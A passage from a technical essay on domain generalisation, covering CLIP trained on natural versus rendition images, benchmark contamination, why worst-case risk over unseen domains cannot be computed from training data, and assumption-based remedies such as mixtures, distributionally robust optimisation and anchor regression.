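They started from LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates, and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine textures, while renditions have flat or simplified ones. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images assigned to a category belonged there. This gave them LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

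The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models that they trained from scratch on equally large sets of 57 million images.

| Training set | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random sample of the same size, but it was no less accurate on natural images. This ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Since both models had the same architecture and amount of training data, the mix of domains is the obvious explanation for the gap.

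Some generalisation remains, because 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes. The classifier that selected LAION-Natural was 98% precise on validation images and 95% precise on a further test sample, which suggests that one to three million of the dataset's images are not clearly natural. Removing them would probably lower the score on renditions further.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored how far each domain lies from the others for CLIP and found that domains from the same standard benchmark cluster together. They take this, along with CLIP's high accuracy, as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy for such models, possibly because of contamination. The clustering does not prove contamination, because a model that had learned to ignore style would also place a sketch of a dog close to a photograph of one.

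In a harder test, Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on 33 other datasets, each with a score for how much it differs from ImageNet. Fine-tuning helped less on datasets with higher scores (correlation −0.76). The score averages two parts, one based on images and one based on class names. The image part alone had a correlation of −0.10, compared with −0.61 for the class-name part, so the result reflects unfamiliar classes more than unfamiliar styles.

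They also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet by training it to represent DomainNet images so that a classifier could not distinguish them from random noise. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on sketches, but also from 80.5% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs. This method takes much less compute than retraining but imitates an unseen domain less closely, because a model that has never been trained on sketches has not learned to confuse them with noise.

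The 2024 paper *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* instead divides the images in five DomainBed datasets by how well a pretrained model's image and text representations agree, calling the well-aligned images "In-Pretraining" and the poorly aligned ones "Out-of-Pretraining". This division depends on what the model has learned, which is not the same as what its training set contained. Most of the benchmark's labels were wrong for images with very low alignment scores.

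### Can anyone check the separation?

One option is to test a model on data that did not exist when it was trained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares six pretrained time-series forecasting models with seven other methods on observations from January 2026 onwards. Every model was released before then, so none could have memorised the answers.

The pretrained models' largest advantage was on Wikipedia page views, where the best of them had a 28% lower error on weekly data than the best classical method. Page views also make up most of the pretraining data of TimesFM, one of the model families compared. To rule out that page views are just easy for all pretrained models, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with a rival family, Chronos, on identical series. TimesFM ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos on page views and only 0.09 places better elsewhere.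 They describe the effect as modest and as an association, not a demonstrated mechanism. Still, we would expect this effect if page views in 2026 are a domain much like page views in 2023, just as a domain with a gain of 10.001 is much like one with a gain of 10.

Another approach tests whether particular data were in the training set. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews such membership tests for language models and concludes that the presence of a single example is close to undetectable, while detecting a whole dataset by combining weak evidence from its examples is much easier. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests whole datasets for the same reason. But neither kind of test would establish that the training and test domains are disjoint. In the CLIP experiments, other pictures in the same style raised the scores, and a search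 for the test images themselves would have missed this overlap. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) accordingly treats "domain-level contamination", where training and test data come from approximately the same distribution, as a separate category from copies and paraphrases.

*LLMSurgeon* (2026) addresses domains more directly by trying to estimate the mixture of sources in a language model's pretraining data. Its controlled experiment uses GPT-2 models trained on three known mixtures of seven sources, in which books, for example, make up 20%, 70% or 2%. Every mixture contains all seven sources, so the experiment tests whether the method can estimate a domain's share, but not whether it can show that the share is zero, as disjointness requires.

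When developers publish their training data, outsiders can search it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a test item in different words or code. The search covered a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data. In two programming benchmarks, they found at least one duplicate for 76% of CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

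Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, but not on a related benchmark. That benchmark is a weak control because the model scored close to chance on it. Still, a leaked domain would produce the gain on the half without duplicates, and deleting every copy of a test item would not prevent it.

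Their counts are lower bounds because they checked only the closest matches and their automated judge missed some duplicates. Such a search can prove that training and test data overlap, but not that they are disjoint. Filtering the test domain out before training, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, is more dependable, but it requires control over the training set and a classifier that can recognise the domain.

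## Why can the supremum not be computed from training data?

Suppose the training and test domains are separate. Guo and colleagues conclude that a learner without access to the test domain cannot compute the worst-case objective during training, and must instead minimise something that the training data determine. Three obstacles lead to this conclusion, each with its own remedy.

### Three obstacles

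The most obvious obstacle is that the learner has no samples from the test domains. A company may know the address of its sixth hospital and the make of its scanner but still have no way to estimate the error rate there. However, the risk can be computed without samples if the test distribution is known in some other way. In the linear example, anyone who knows the three equations and the test gain of −200 can use the risk formula to get 277.4 for the pooled ERM predictor.

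Usually, though, nobody has specified E_ts. The company may know that it will expand but not where, and samples from a sixth hospital would not determine the risk at a seventh. Guo and colleagues note that earlier work often computes the supremum on a test domain chosen to differ strongly from the training domains. The supremum over a single domain is the risk on that domain, so the result depends on which domain is chosen. The ERM predictor's risk, for example, is 0.037 at β = 15 and 277.4 at β = −200.

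Finally, E_ts may contain infinitely many domains, and the supremum may be infinite. If labelled data were available at any gain, testing the ERM predictor at β = −10, −100 and −1,000 would give risks of about 4.2, 80 and 6,106. Each result is a lower bound on the supremum, but no finite list of results gives an upper bound. The formula for the ERM predictor's risk does give one over any closed interval of β. The risk is a convex quadratic in β, so it is largest at one of the two ends, and evaluating it at both is enough.

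Letting E_ts contain every distribution, as a precaution, makes the supremum useless for comparing classifiers. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) remark in a footnote to *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* that for any fixed predictor one can define a distribution on which its risk is high. For a deterministic classifier, we can keep the inputs and give each one a label that the classifier does not predict, which makes its 0–1 risk 1. Every deterministic classifier therefore has the same worst-case risk over all distributions, and we can compute it without any data. Albuquerque and colleagues infer that one has to assume something about the test domains. Usually the test domains are limited in some way that the learner does not know, and this case is harder.

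### Two families with the same training data

Take the pooled ERM predictor, whose exact coefficients are 17/92 on X1 and 5/92 on X2. Its risk at gain β is

R = [(75 − 5β)² + (92 − 5β)² + 25] / 8464.

Suppose β can range from 5 to 25 in a narrow family of domains and from −200 to 25 in a wide one. Both families contain the training gains, 10 and 20.

| Gain | Risk of the ERM predictor | In the narrow family? | In the wide family? |
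|---|---|---|---|
| β = 25 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| β = 5 | 0.83 | yes | yes |
| β = −200 | 277.4 | no | yes |

The largest risk is at an end of the interval, so the supremum is 0.83 in the narrow family and 277.4 in the wide one. Removing the two training domains from the test set changes neither number.

No function of the training data can return the right supremum for both families. Let T be any procedure that estimates the supremum from the training data. The distributions at β = 10 and β = 20 are the same in both families, so the training data, and therefore the output of T, have the same distribution whichever family is the real one. If T returns 0.83, it is right about the narrow family and wrong by 276.6 about the wide one. For any number t, the distances from t to 0.83 and from t to 277.4 add up to at least 276.6, so t misses one of them by at least 138.3. Averaging over random samples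 and any randomness inside T shows that the expected error is also at least 138.3 in one of the two families.

The same proof works for any predictor and any training domains, as long as two candidate test sets are compatible with the training domains but give different suprema. Kostin and colleagues describe this kind of situation with a term from econometrics, calling two models observationally equivalent if they induce the same training distributions.

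The proof holds however long T runs and however large its sample is. A million patients at β = 10 would give an estimate of the ERM predictor's risk there with a standard error of about 0.0004, but 0.83 and 277.4 would both remain possible values of the supremum. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, call it "difficult" to minimise the worst-case risk directly, because one cannot evaluate the maximum over all domains from the training domains alone. That reason is stronger than "difficult" suggests, since a faster computer cannot make up for information missing from the training data.

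More training domains can show that a proposed family is too small, but not that it is large enough. Data from gains of 12 or 18 fit both families equally well. A hospital with a gain of −50 would rule out the narrow family and raise the lower bound on the supremum to 26.3, but it would not rule out a family that reaches −400.

### What unlabelled test inputs would add

Unlabelled inputs from a test domain address part of the first obstacle. In the linear example, a learner that assumes the three equations hold can estimate the gain from these inputs and then compute the ERM predictor's risk. Without that assumption, inputs from β = −200 are compatible with a risk of 277.4, but also with a risk of 0, since the labels could equal the ERM predictions.

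Suppose we know the whole training distribution and the whole distribution of test inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that we can then identify an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy if and only if our assumptions and these two distributions allow only one P(Y|X) in the test domain. In this sense, predicting a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

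They illustrate this with a case where covariate shift and label shift fit the same data. The medical sign from earlier, present in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones, gives a simple version. Half the training population is sick. At a new hospital, unlabelled records show the sign in 26% of patients. If sick and healthy people there show the sign at the same rates as before (label shift), 10% of the patients are sick. If a patient with the sign is still 80% likely to be sick, and one without it 20% likely (covariate shift), 35.6% are sick. A rule that classifies everyone as healthy has a risk of 0.10 in the first case and 0.356 in the second, and it is impossible to determine which case holds from unlabelled records, however many there are.

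Unlabelled data from a new domain can still help estimate a model's accuracy there. If a model is 90% accurate on held-out training-domain data, Garg and colleagues' Average Thresholded Confidence method finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, then predicts the accuracy in the new domain as the share of its inputs above that level. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method relies on confidence falling when accuracy falls, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. In the third country of the cow example, a classifier that looks only at the background would be about as confident as before, so the method would predict an accuracy of about 85% when the real figure is 10%.

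Even a perfect estimate would concern only the domain that supplied the inputs. For the supremum over E_ts, it is one more lower bound.

### Finding the best predictor without computing its risk

The objective is to find the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk (the minimiser), which can be easier than computing that risk (the value). When β can be any real number, every linear predictor that uses the instrument has infinite worst-case risk, so X1 is the minimiser, and we can identify it without estimating a finite supremum for those predictors.

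With a small change to the example, we can know the minimiser of the worst-case risk but not the value of that risk. Suppose that β can still be any real number, but that the noise U can also have a larger variance in some test domains, up to an unknown limit s. The worst-case risk of X1 is then s. No predictor can do better, because X1 is still the best guess of Y at β = 0, so X1 is optimal whatever s is. But we cannot determine s from the training data, in which the variance is 1.

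This works only because we have assumed which equations stay fixed. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) therefore ask, in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, when the training distribution identifies a minimax solution. Several causal models can induce the same training distribution, and each may lead to a different minimax problem with different solutions, as *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) also stresses. If one function solves the minimax problem for every model that fits the training distribution, the learner can use it without knowing which model is true.

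The linear example has cases of both kinds. The ERM predictor's worst-case risk is 277.4 over the wide family and infinite over the family of all real gains, but X1 is the best linear predictor for both. The narrow and wide families have different best linear predictors. For the narrow family, with gains from 5 to 25, the best is about 0.618X1 + 0.046X2, with a worst-case risk of 0.618. For the wide family it is X1, with a worst-case risk of 1. For this pair, the training data determine neither the value nor the minimiser.

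Toyota and Fukumizu prove a positive result of this type for IRM. In their family of domains, the distribution of the label given one part of the input stays fixed and everything else can change. Under certain conditions, the predictor with the lowest training risk among those built on features invariant across the training domains also minimises the worst-case risk over the whole family. The most demanding condition is that the features invariant across the training domains are exactly those invariant across all domains. Training data cannot confirm this, and Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet found sufficient conditions for it in their general setting.

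In the linear example, a feature such as h = X2 − 13.3X1 can look invariant by accident. The expected label given h is 0.060h at both β = 10 and β = 20, so h passes the test of an equal expected label in both training domains. But the expected label is 0.073h at β = 15 and −0.005h at β = −200. Toyota and Fukumizu use a stricter test that compares the whole distribution of the label. h fails this test because the variance of Y around its expected value is 1.60 at β = 10 and 0.40 at β = 20. If both training hospitals had the same gain, however, the instrument itself would pass even the stricter test.

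Other authors assume a different structure. Robey (2024) states in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that generalising to arbitrary test domains is impossible and that researchers therefore assume further structure. The chapter reproduces *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021), which assumes that domains differ only through a transformation of the inputs, such as a change in how a hospital stains its tissue samples, while the label stays the same. This assumption is plausible for tumour images but false in the linear example, where a change in β changes the best guess of Y for a given input. Arjovsky, who calls his project a "quest for assumptions", compares the assumptions behind many such methods in his thesis.

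Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, ask what a learner can achieve with no assumption connecting the training and test domains. Each training domain eliminates the predictors whose error there exceeds some threshold. The data then "provide no basis for preferring one surviving hypothesis over another" on an unseen domain. They therefore aim for a learner that does almost as well on every target domain as the worst surviving predictor does there. They prove this is achievable, but the guarantee can be very weak. With a threshold of 1 in the linear example, X1 and the ERM predictor both survive, so the analogous guarantee would allow a risk of at least 277.4 at β = −200. Dwork and colleagues accept this, saying the guarantee "appropriately becomes vacuous" when the training domains are uninformative.

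### Does all induction have this problem?

One might object that if the two-families argument rules out out-of-distribution prediction, it seems that it should rule out ordinary statistics as well. No finite sample determines what comes next, even for new patients at the same hospital. Albuquerque and colleagues point out that the i.i.d. assumption is unverifiable, since nobody has access to the distribution itself.

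The two-families argument does not apply to i.i.d. sampling, because some i.i.d. samples are much less probable under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 100 patients drawn independently from a hospital. If its risk there were 10% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The result is therefore strong evidence that the risk is lower, and the same result on more patients would be stronger evidence. In the two-families argument, the training data have the same probability under both families, so even data from 100 million patients would not change the odds between them.

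The objection is right that i.i.d. sampling is also an assumption, and the two-families argument applies even at a single hospital if next year's patients may not satisfy it. But an investigator can often make the assumption true by design, for example by randomly choosing which patient records to set aside for testing, whereas nobody can randomly sample hospitals that do not exist yet.

Limiting the set of candidate predictors also helps far more in ordinary learning. If one of three yes/no rules is true, about 104 independent examples let a learner be 99% sure of having eliminated every rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that no number of examples is enough when an adversary chooses which inputs the learner sees. At least two of the three rules agree on any input, because there are only two labels. If there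 are infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules therefore agrees on infinitely many of them. The adversary can build a training set of any size from those inputs, and the learner receives the same labelled data whichever of the two rules is true.

In Yang and colleagues' setting, one fixed rule labels every input, so wider coverage can solve the problem. They prove that if every input has some chance of appearing in training, a finite sample is enough to learn any finite set of rules to a chosen accuracy. Coverage is not enough in the linear example, because the best guess of the label changes with the gain even though every input can occur at every gain.

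Sampling the domains at random would restore some of the missing evidence. If the two training gains were drawn independently and uniformly from the true family, two gains between 5 and 25 would be about 127 times as probable under the narrow family as under the wide one. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds the expected risk on unseen domains by the training loss plus terms for model-class complexity and sampling error, and the sampling terms shrink with more domains and more examples in each. But this bounds only an average over domains. A domain that comes up once in a thousand draws will be missing from 20 training domains 98% of the time. Such a domain hardly affects the average if the loss is bounded, but it can determine the supremum on its own.

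## Under what assumptions does the worst case become computable?

The worst-case risk can be computed from the training data only if every family of test domains that fits both the data and the assumptions has the same supremum of risk. Strong assumptions ensure this by tying the test domains closely to the training domains. Under weaker assumptions, the user has to supply a number that cannot be determined from the data.

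### Mixtures of training domains

The strongest common assumption is that every test domain is a mixture of training domains, with a fraction α₁ of its examples coming from the first, α₂ from the second, and so on. In the cow example, 80% of cows are on grass in one training country and 90% in the other. A country with 85% is an equal mixture of the two, but the country with 10% is not a mixture, because every mixture has between 80% and 90%.

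Risk is an expected value, and an expected value over a mixture is the weighted average of the expected values over its parts. For a test domain e with weights αᵢ, this gives

R^e(f) = Σ αᵢ Rⁱ(f) ≤ maxᵢ Rⁱ(f),

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The largest training risk is therefore an upper bound. It is also the least upper bound if E_ts contains all the mixtures apart from the training domains themselves, since a mixture with nearly all its weight on the worst training domain has nearly the same risk. For the pooled ERM predictor, the supremum is 0.285, its risk at β = 10. The proof works for any predictor and any loss with finite training risks, and we can estimate the supremum from held-out training data.

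A domain halfway between two training domains need not be a mixture of them. At β = 15, every instrument has a gain of 15, while in an equal mixture half the instruments have a gain of 10 and half have a gain of 20. The ERM predictor's risk is 0.037 at β = 15 and 0.185 on the mixture. For linear predictors, the largest training risk still bounds the risk at β = 15, because their risk is convex in β. This bound can fail for nonlinear predictors. Suppose a predictor equals X1 except near X1 = 3, X2 = 45, where it equals X1 plus a large constant. Inputs near that point are about 2.0 times as common at β = 15 as at β = 10, and 1.8 times as common as at β = 20. With a large enough constant, the risk at β = 15 exceeds both training risks.

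Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, propose calling data "out-of-distribution" only if it lies outside mixtures of the training distributions. Their risk bound for such data includes the distance to the nearest mixture. They trained networks to tell birds from cats in images rotated by 0° and 60°. More training data steadily lowered the error at small test rotations but not at large ones. They attribute the good results to interpolation within the training mixture, but a mixture of images at 0° and 60° contains no images at 30°. The success at 30° must come from how the network generalises, which the mixture proof does not cover.

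Allowing negative weights extends the family beyond the mixtures. In the cow example, weights of 8 on the first country and −7 on the second give a country with 10% of cows on grass, and the same weights give the right risk for the background rule, 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. But the user must then decide how negative the weights may be. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* treats interpolation and extrapolation as reweighting of training groups, and proves that extrapolation is computationally much harder, although the two need similar amounts of data.

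### A ball around the training distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation usually allows every test distribution within some distance ρ of the training distribution. For a linear predictor, squared loss and the Wasserstein distance, we can work out the worst case by hand. The error on a data point is Y − aX1 − bX2. Moving the point (X1, X2, Y) by a distance t changes this error by at most t√(1 + a² + b²). An adversary who may move the data by ρ in root mean square does the most damage by moving each point in the direction that enlarges its error, in proportion to the error it already has. The root-mean-square error then grows by ρ√(1 + a² + b²), so

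worst-case risk = (√R + ρ√(1 + a² + b²))²,

where R is the risk on the pooled training distribution. The training data determine everything in this formula except ρ.

| Predictor | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 250 | Actual risk at β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.185 | 2.10 | about 65,000 | 277.4 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 5.83 | about 126,000 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 5.83 | about 63,000 | 2 |

When the ball is large enough to contain β = −200 (a radius of more than 250), X1 has the highest worst-case risk of the three predictors, even though it has the lowest risk at β = −200 itself. Such a ball also includes shifts that change the relation between X1 and Y, and these raise the risk of the predictor X1 most because it has the largest coefficients. Under this formula, ERM has a lower worst-case risk than X1 at every radius. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes that a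 ball describes the size of a shift without modelling how it arises. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies shifts of known direction but unknown size, and finds that hedging against the whole ball can hurt performance when the actual shift is far from the ball's worst case.

The choice of distance also matters. Arjovsky reports a result by Hu and colleagues on f-divergences, which compare how probable each example is under two distributions. For classification, ranking predictors by their worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by training risk, so it gives no reason to prefer another predictor to the one ERM selects. The adversary can only change how common each example is. Under the 0–1 loss, all mistakes count equally, so the highest error rate the adversary can cause within a given ball depends only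 on the training error. For example, with the chi-squared divergence and a radius of 0.25, a training error of 0.10 becomes 0.25 and one of 0.20 becomes 0.40, whichever examples the classifier gets wrong.

A standard way to choose ρ from data protects against sampling error in the training distribution, not against a change of domain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics* (Fang et al., 2026) explains that the radius must be large enough for the ball around the observed sample to contain the true distribution with high probability. The required radius shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and a ball of radius zero contains no new domain.

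To cover new domains, ρ must be at least the distance to the farthest of them. It could be set to a multiple of the distance between the training domains β = 10 and β = 20, which is about 14.1. Reaching β = −200 takes a multiple of more than 17. The choice of multiple is a guess about E_ts, and by the two-families argument the training data cannot correct it.

### Shifts in directions already seen

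If we know how a shift arises, we can replace the ball with a much smaller family of test distributions. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple case in which the test inputs contain extra measurement noise, independent of everything else and with variance up to γ in each input. The worst-case risk is then the training risk plus γ times the sum of the squared coefficients. This is the objective of ridge regression, a common method for keeping coefficients small.

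Their own method uses differences between training domains to learn which shifts to expect. It needs an "anchor", a variable that influences the data but that nothing else in the system influences, such as which hospital a patient attends. Anchor regression splits the prediction error into a part that is a linear function of the anchor and a remainder. If the anchor is the hospital, the first part is simply the average error at each hospital. The method then minimises

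(mean square of the remainder) + γ × (mean square of the anchor part).

At γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares, which is a form of pooled ERM. A larger γ penalises predictors whose average error differs between hospitals. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables regression, an older method for estimating causal effects.

Anchor regression does not help when the instrument's gain varies. All the variables have mean zero at every gain, so the errors of every linear predictor average to zero in each domain. The penalty is therefore zero, and the method returns the ERM predictor for every positive γ.

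A variant of the example does suit the method. Fix the gain at 10 and let the instrument have an offset d that differs between hospitals, so that X2 = 10Y + d + V. The training domains are d = −1 and d = 1, in equal shares. The risk at offset d is

R = (1 − a − 10b)² + (1 − 10b)² + b² + b²d².

The average error at offset d is −bd, so the mean square of the anchor part over the two training domains is b². Anchor regression therefore minimises the first three terms plus γb², which equals the worst-case risk over all offsets with d² ≤ γ. The minimiser has a = (1 + γ)/(101 + γ) and b = 10/(101 + γ).

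| Predictor | d = ±1 | d = ±10 | d = ±30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (γ = 1), 0.020X1 + 0.098X2 | 0.020 | 0.97 | 8.66 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 100), 0.502X1 + 0.050X2 | 0.257 | 0.50 | 2.48 |
| X1 alone (limit of large γ) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two training domains with offsets of size 1 are enough to compute the worst case for offsets up to size 10. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version for linear structural models, in which every variable is a linear function of other variables, the anchor and noise. The penalty equals the largest increase in risk that shifts of bounded strength can cause in the directions in which the anchor already moves the data. This holds even when the anchor influences the label directly or acts through hidden variables, either of which would invalidate instrumental variables regression as a way to find causal effects.

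The user still has to choose γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue for a finite value because real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large and a predictor built to withstand any shift loses a lot of accuracy. In the table, X1's risk at the training offsets is about 50 times that of ERM. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026), the difference between two training domains likewise determines the directions of possible shifts, and the user sets their strength through γ.

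### From variation in training to variation elsewhere

*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) makes an assumption about features, whereas the methods so far describe the shift itself. This assumption also covers nonlinear classifiers. The paper defines a feature's variation over a set of domains as the largest distance between its distributions in any two of the domains, given the same label. The feature's informativeness measures how far apart its distributions are for different labels, in the domain where they are closest.

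A problem is "learnable" in their sense if some expansion function s limits how much variation can grow between the training domains and the full set of domains. If a sufficiently informative feature has variation v over the training domains, its variation over all domains must be at most s(v). The function s must be increasing and approach zero as v does, so an informative feature that doesn't vary across the training domains doesn't vary across the full set either.

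Given s, Ye and colleagues bound the gap between the largest risk over all domains and the largest training risk. For classifiers with a linear last layer and a bounded loss, the gap is at most a constant times s(v), where v is now the largest variation of any combination of the classifier's features. They also prove that the gap is at least another constant times s(v) for some learnable problems, so no general bound can have a better rate.

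The background in the cow photographs shows how much depends on s. Measured by total variation distance, the background's variation is 0.1 between the two training countries and 0.8 once the third country is added. Its informativeness in training is 0.6, so s(0.1) must be at least 0.8 unless the threshold for informative features is above 0.6. The training photographs can't distinguish this family of domains from one in which s(0.1) is 0.1. Ye and colleagues also give a case in which colour always matches the label in training and always mismatches it elsewhere. No expansion function can cover this case, because the variation in training is zero.

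### Shifts in unseen directions

Anchor regression gives no guarantee if a test shift points in a new direction. Kostin and colleagues ask how well any method could do in that case. In their linear model, each domain e has

X_e = A_e + η and Y_e = w*ᵀX_e + ξ.

Here X_e is the vector of inputs, A_e is a shift that differs between domains, and w* is a vector of coefficients that is the same in every domain. The distribution of the noise terms η and ξ is also the same across domains, but the two may be correlated, for example because a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label. The shift is independent of the noise, and one reference domain has no shift.

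The learner can find w* only in directions where the training domains shift. The average product of inputs and label in domain e differs from the same average in the reference domain by 𝔼[A_eA_eᵀ]w*, because the noise contributes equally to both. This difference contains no information about w* in directions where A_e is always zero. We can add any vector in those directions to w*, adjust the correlation between the noise terms to compensate, and get exactly the same training distributions. The original and modified models are therefore observationally equivalent in the sense introduced earlier.

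In the offset example, the training domains shift only X2. The data therefore show that X2 has a coefficient of zero in the equation for Y, but they do not determine the coefficient of X1. X1 could raise Y by one unit per unit, as in the equations that generated the data, or it could lower Y while a hidden cause that raises both makes them positively correlated. These two possibilities imply different values of Y at a new hospital whose patients have higher values of X1.

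Since the training data leave several models possible, each with its own worst-case risk, Kostin and colleagues take a second supremum over all of them. They call the result the worst-case robust risk:

sup over models that fit the training data, of sup over test domains allowed by that model, of the risk of f.

This quantity depends only on the training distributions and on bounds that the user states. One bound limits the test shifts to a mean-square size set by γ in seen directions and γ′ in unseen ones. Another limits the length of w* to at most C, without which the outer supremum could be infinite. Their Theorem 3.1 then gives the worst-case robust risk of a linear predictor with coefficients w as

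γ′(C_ker + ‖w_new‖)² + γ(w_S − w)ᵀM(w_S − w) + R⁰(w).

The last term, R⁰(w), is the risk in the reference domain. The middle term is the extra risk from shifts in seen directions, which the matrix M describes. It contains w_S, the part of w* that the training data identify. When M is taken from the training shifts, as in anchor regression, this term plays the same role as the anchor penalty.

The first term is new. C_ker = √(C² − ‖w_S‖²) is the maximum length of the unidentified part of w*, and ‖w_new‖ is the length of the part of w in the unseen test directions. In the worst model that fits the data, these two parts point in opposite directions. A shift then moves the label one way and the prediction the other, so the gap between them grows by C_ker + ‖w_new‖ per unit of shift.

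For the offset example with C = 2, the reference domain is an instrument with no offset, whose risk we can compute from the two training domains. The formula becomes

γ′(2 + |a|)² + γb² + (1 − a − 10b)² + (1 − 10b)² + b².

The table sets γ to 100, which allows offsets up to 10, and varies the size of the shifts in X1.

| Predictor | No shift in X1 (γ′ = 0) | γ′ = 1 | γ′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 0.020X1 + 0.098X2 | 0.97 | 5.05 | 17.3 |
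| Anchor regression, 0.502X1 + 0.050X2 | 0.50 | 6.76 | 25.6 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 10 | 37 |
| Ignoring X1, 0.066X2 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 16.7 |

Anchor regression is the best of the four when X1 does not shift, but does worse than ERM when it does. It protects against offsets by relying more on X1, and the training data do not show what happens when X1 shifts. The predictor X1 does worst under new shifts. If the original equations are true, its risk is 1 however far X1 shifts, but a learner with only these training data cannot know that the equations are true.

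The worst-case risk grows with γ′ for every predictor. Even a predictor with no weight in the unseen directions has a first term of γ′C_ker², because the label may still change when the inputs do. For large γ′, the best achievable risk is exactly γ′C_ker² plus a constant. It rises more steeply for small γ′, because the best predictor still puts some weight on the unseen directions.

When γ′ is large, the best predictor gives zero weight to the unseen directions. Increasing |a| slightly from zero adds about 2γ′C_ker|a| to the first term. It also improves the fit in the reference domain, which reduces the risk by an amount proportional to |a|, but this reduction does not grow with γ′. Once γ′ passes some threshold, the increase exceeds the reduction even for a tiny weight. In the example, the threshold is γ′ ≈ 0.17, so a shift in X1 of less than half its standard deviation is enough. The threshold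 stated in the theorem has to hold for every model of this kind and is much larger here, at about 200.

### The gene-expression experiment

Kostin and colleagues tested their predictor on measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells, some of which had one gene suppressed by a CRISPR technique. They selected 28 genes and predicted each one's activity from that of the three genes most strongly related to it. For each of the 28 genes, they built three training sets, each combining 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed.

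The test cells came partly from the same intervention used in training and partly from interventions on the other two input genes, which shift the data in directions unseen in training. Cells from unseen directions made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test set. Kostin and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift by restricting the test set to cells closer to or farther from the untreated average.

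They compared their predictor with ordinary least squares, anchor regression and two related methods. DRIG extends anchor regression to shifts that change the variance of the inputs. Invariant causal prediction looks for sets of inputs whose relation to the target stays the same across training domains.

Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when no test cells came from unseen directions. Once some did, both methods did worse than ordinary least squares, and their gap to the worst-case robust predictor widened as the share of these cells grew. As the shifts became stronger, the error of the worst-case robust predictor stayed fairly stable, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably.

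The theory predicts this change in ranking, and it appears here in data not generated from the linear model. But the 0% condition uses new cells from an intervention present in training, so it is closer to a test on a training domain than on an unseen one. The results are also averages over 84 combinations of target gene and training set, not worst cases, and they come from one data set with one fixed setting per method. They support the advice to put less weight on unseen directions more strongly than they support the exact formula.

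### What the user still has to supply

Kostin and colleagues name the linear setting as their main limitation, though they expect the ideas to extend to inputs that depend nonlinearly on hidden variables, if those variables shift linearly. Their model also excludes shifts that act directly on the label or on hidden causes.

The worst-case risk can depend strongly on C, the bound on the length of w*. In the offset example with γ′ = 1, raising C from 2 to 3 raises the worst-case robust risk of the predictor that ignores X1 from 4.67 to 9.67, although both values of C fit the training data equally well. The training data also don't determine γ and γ′, the bounds on the test shift, so they have to be assumed, like the radius ρ in distributionally robust optimisation.

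This framework does not cover the original example, in which the gain varies. The model requires shifts to be independent of the noise, but changing the gain from 10 to β adds (β − 10)Y to the reading, an amount that depends on the noise in Y. For that example, the user has to supply the three equations and a range for β instead.

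## Would an average or a quantile over domains be a better target?

To compute a worst case, the user has to state which test domains are possible and how far they can shift. The user could instead assume that the training domains are a random sample of the domains that exist, and aim for a low risk in a typical new one.

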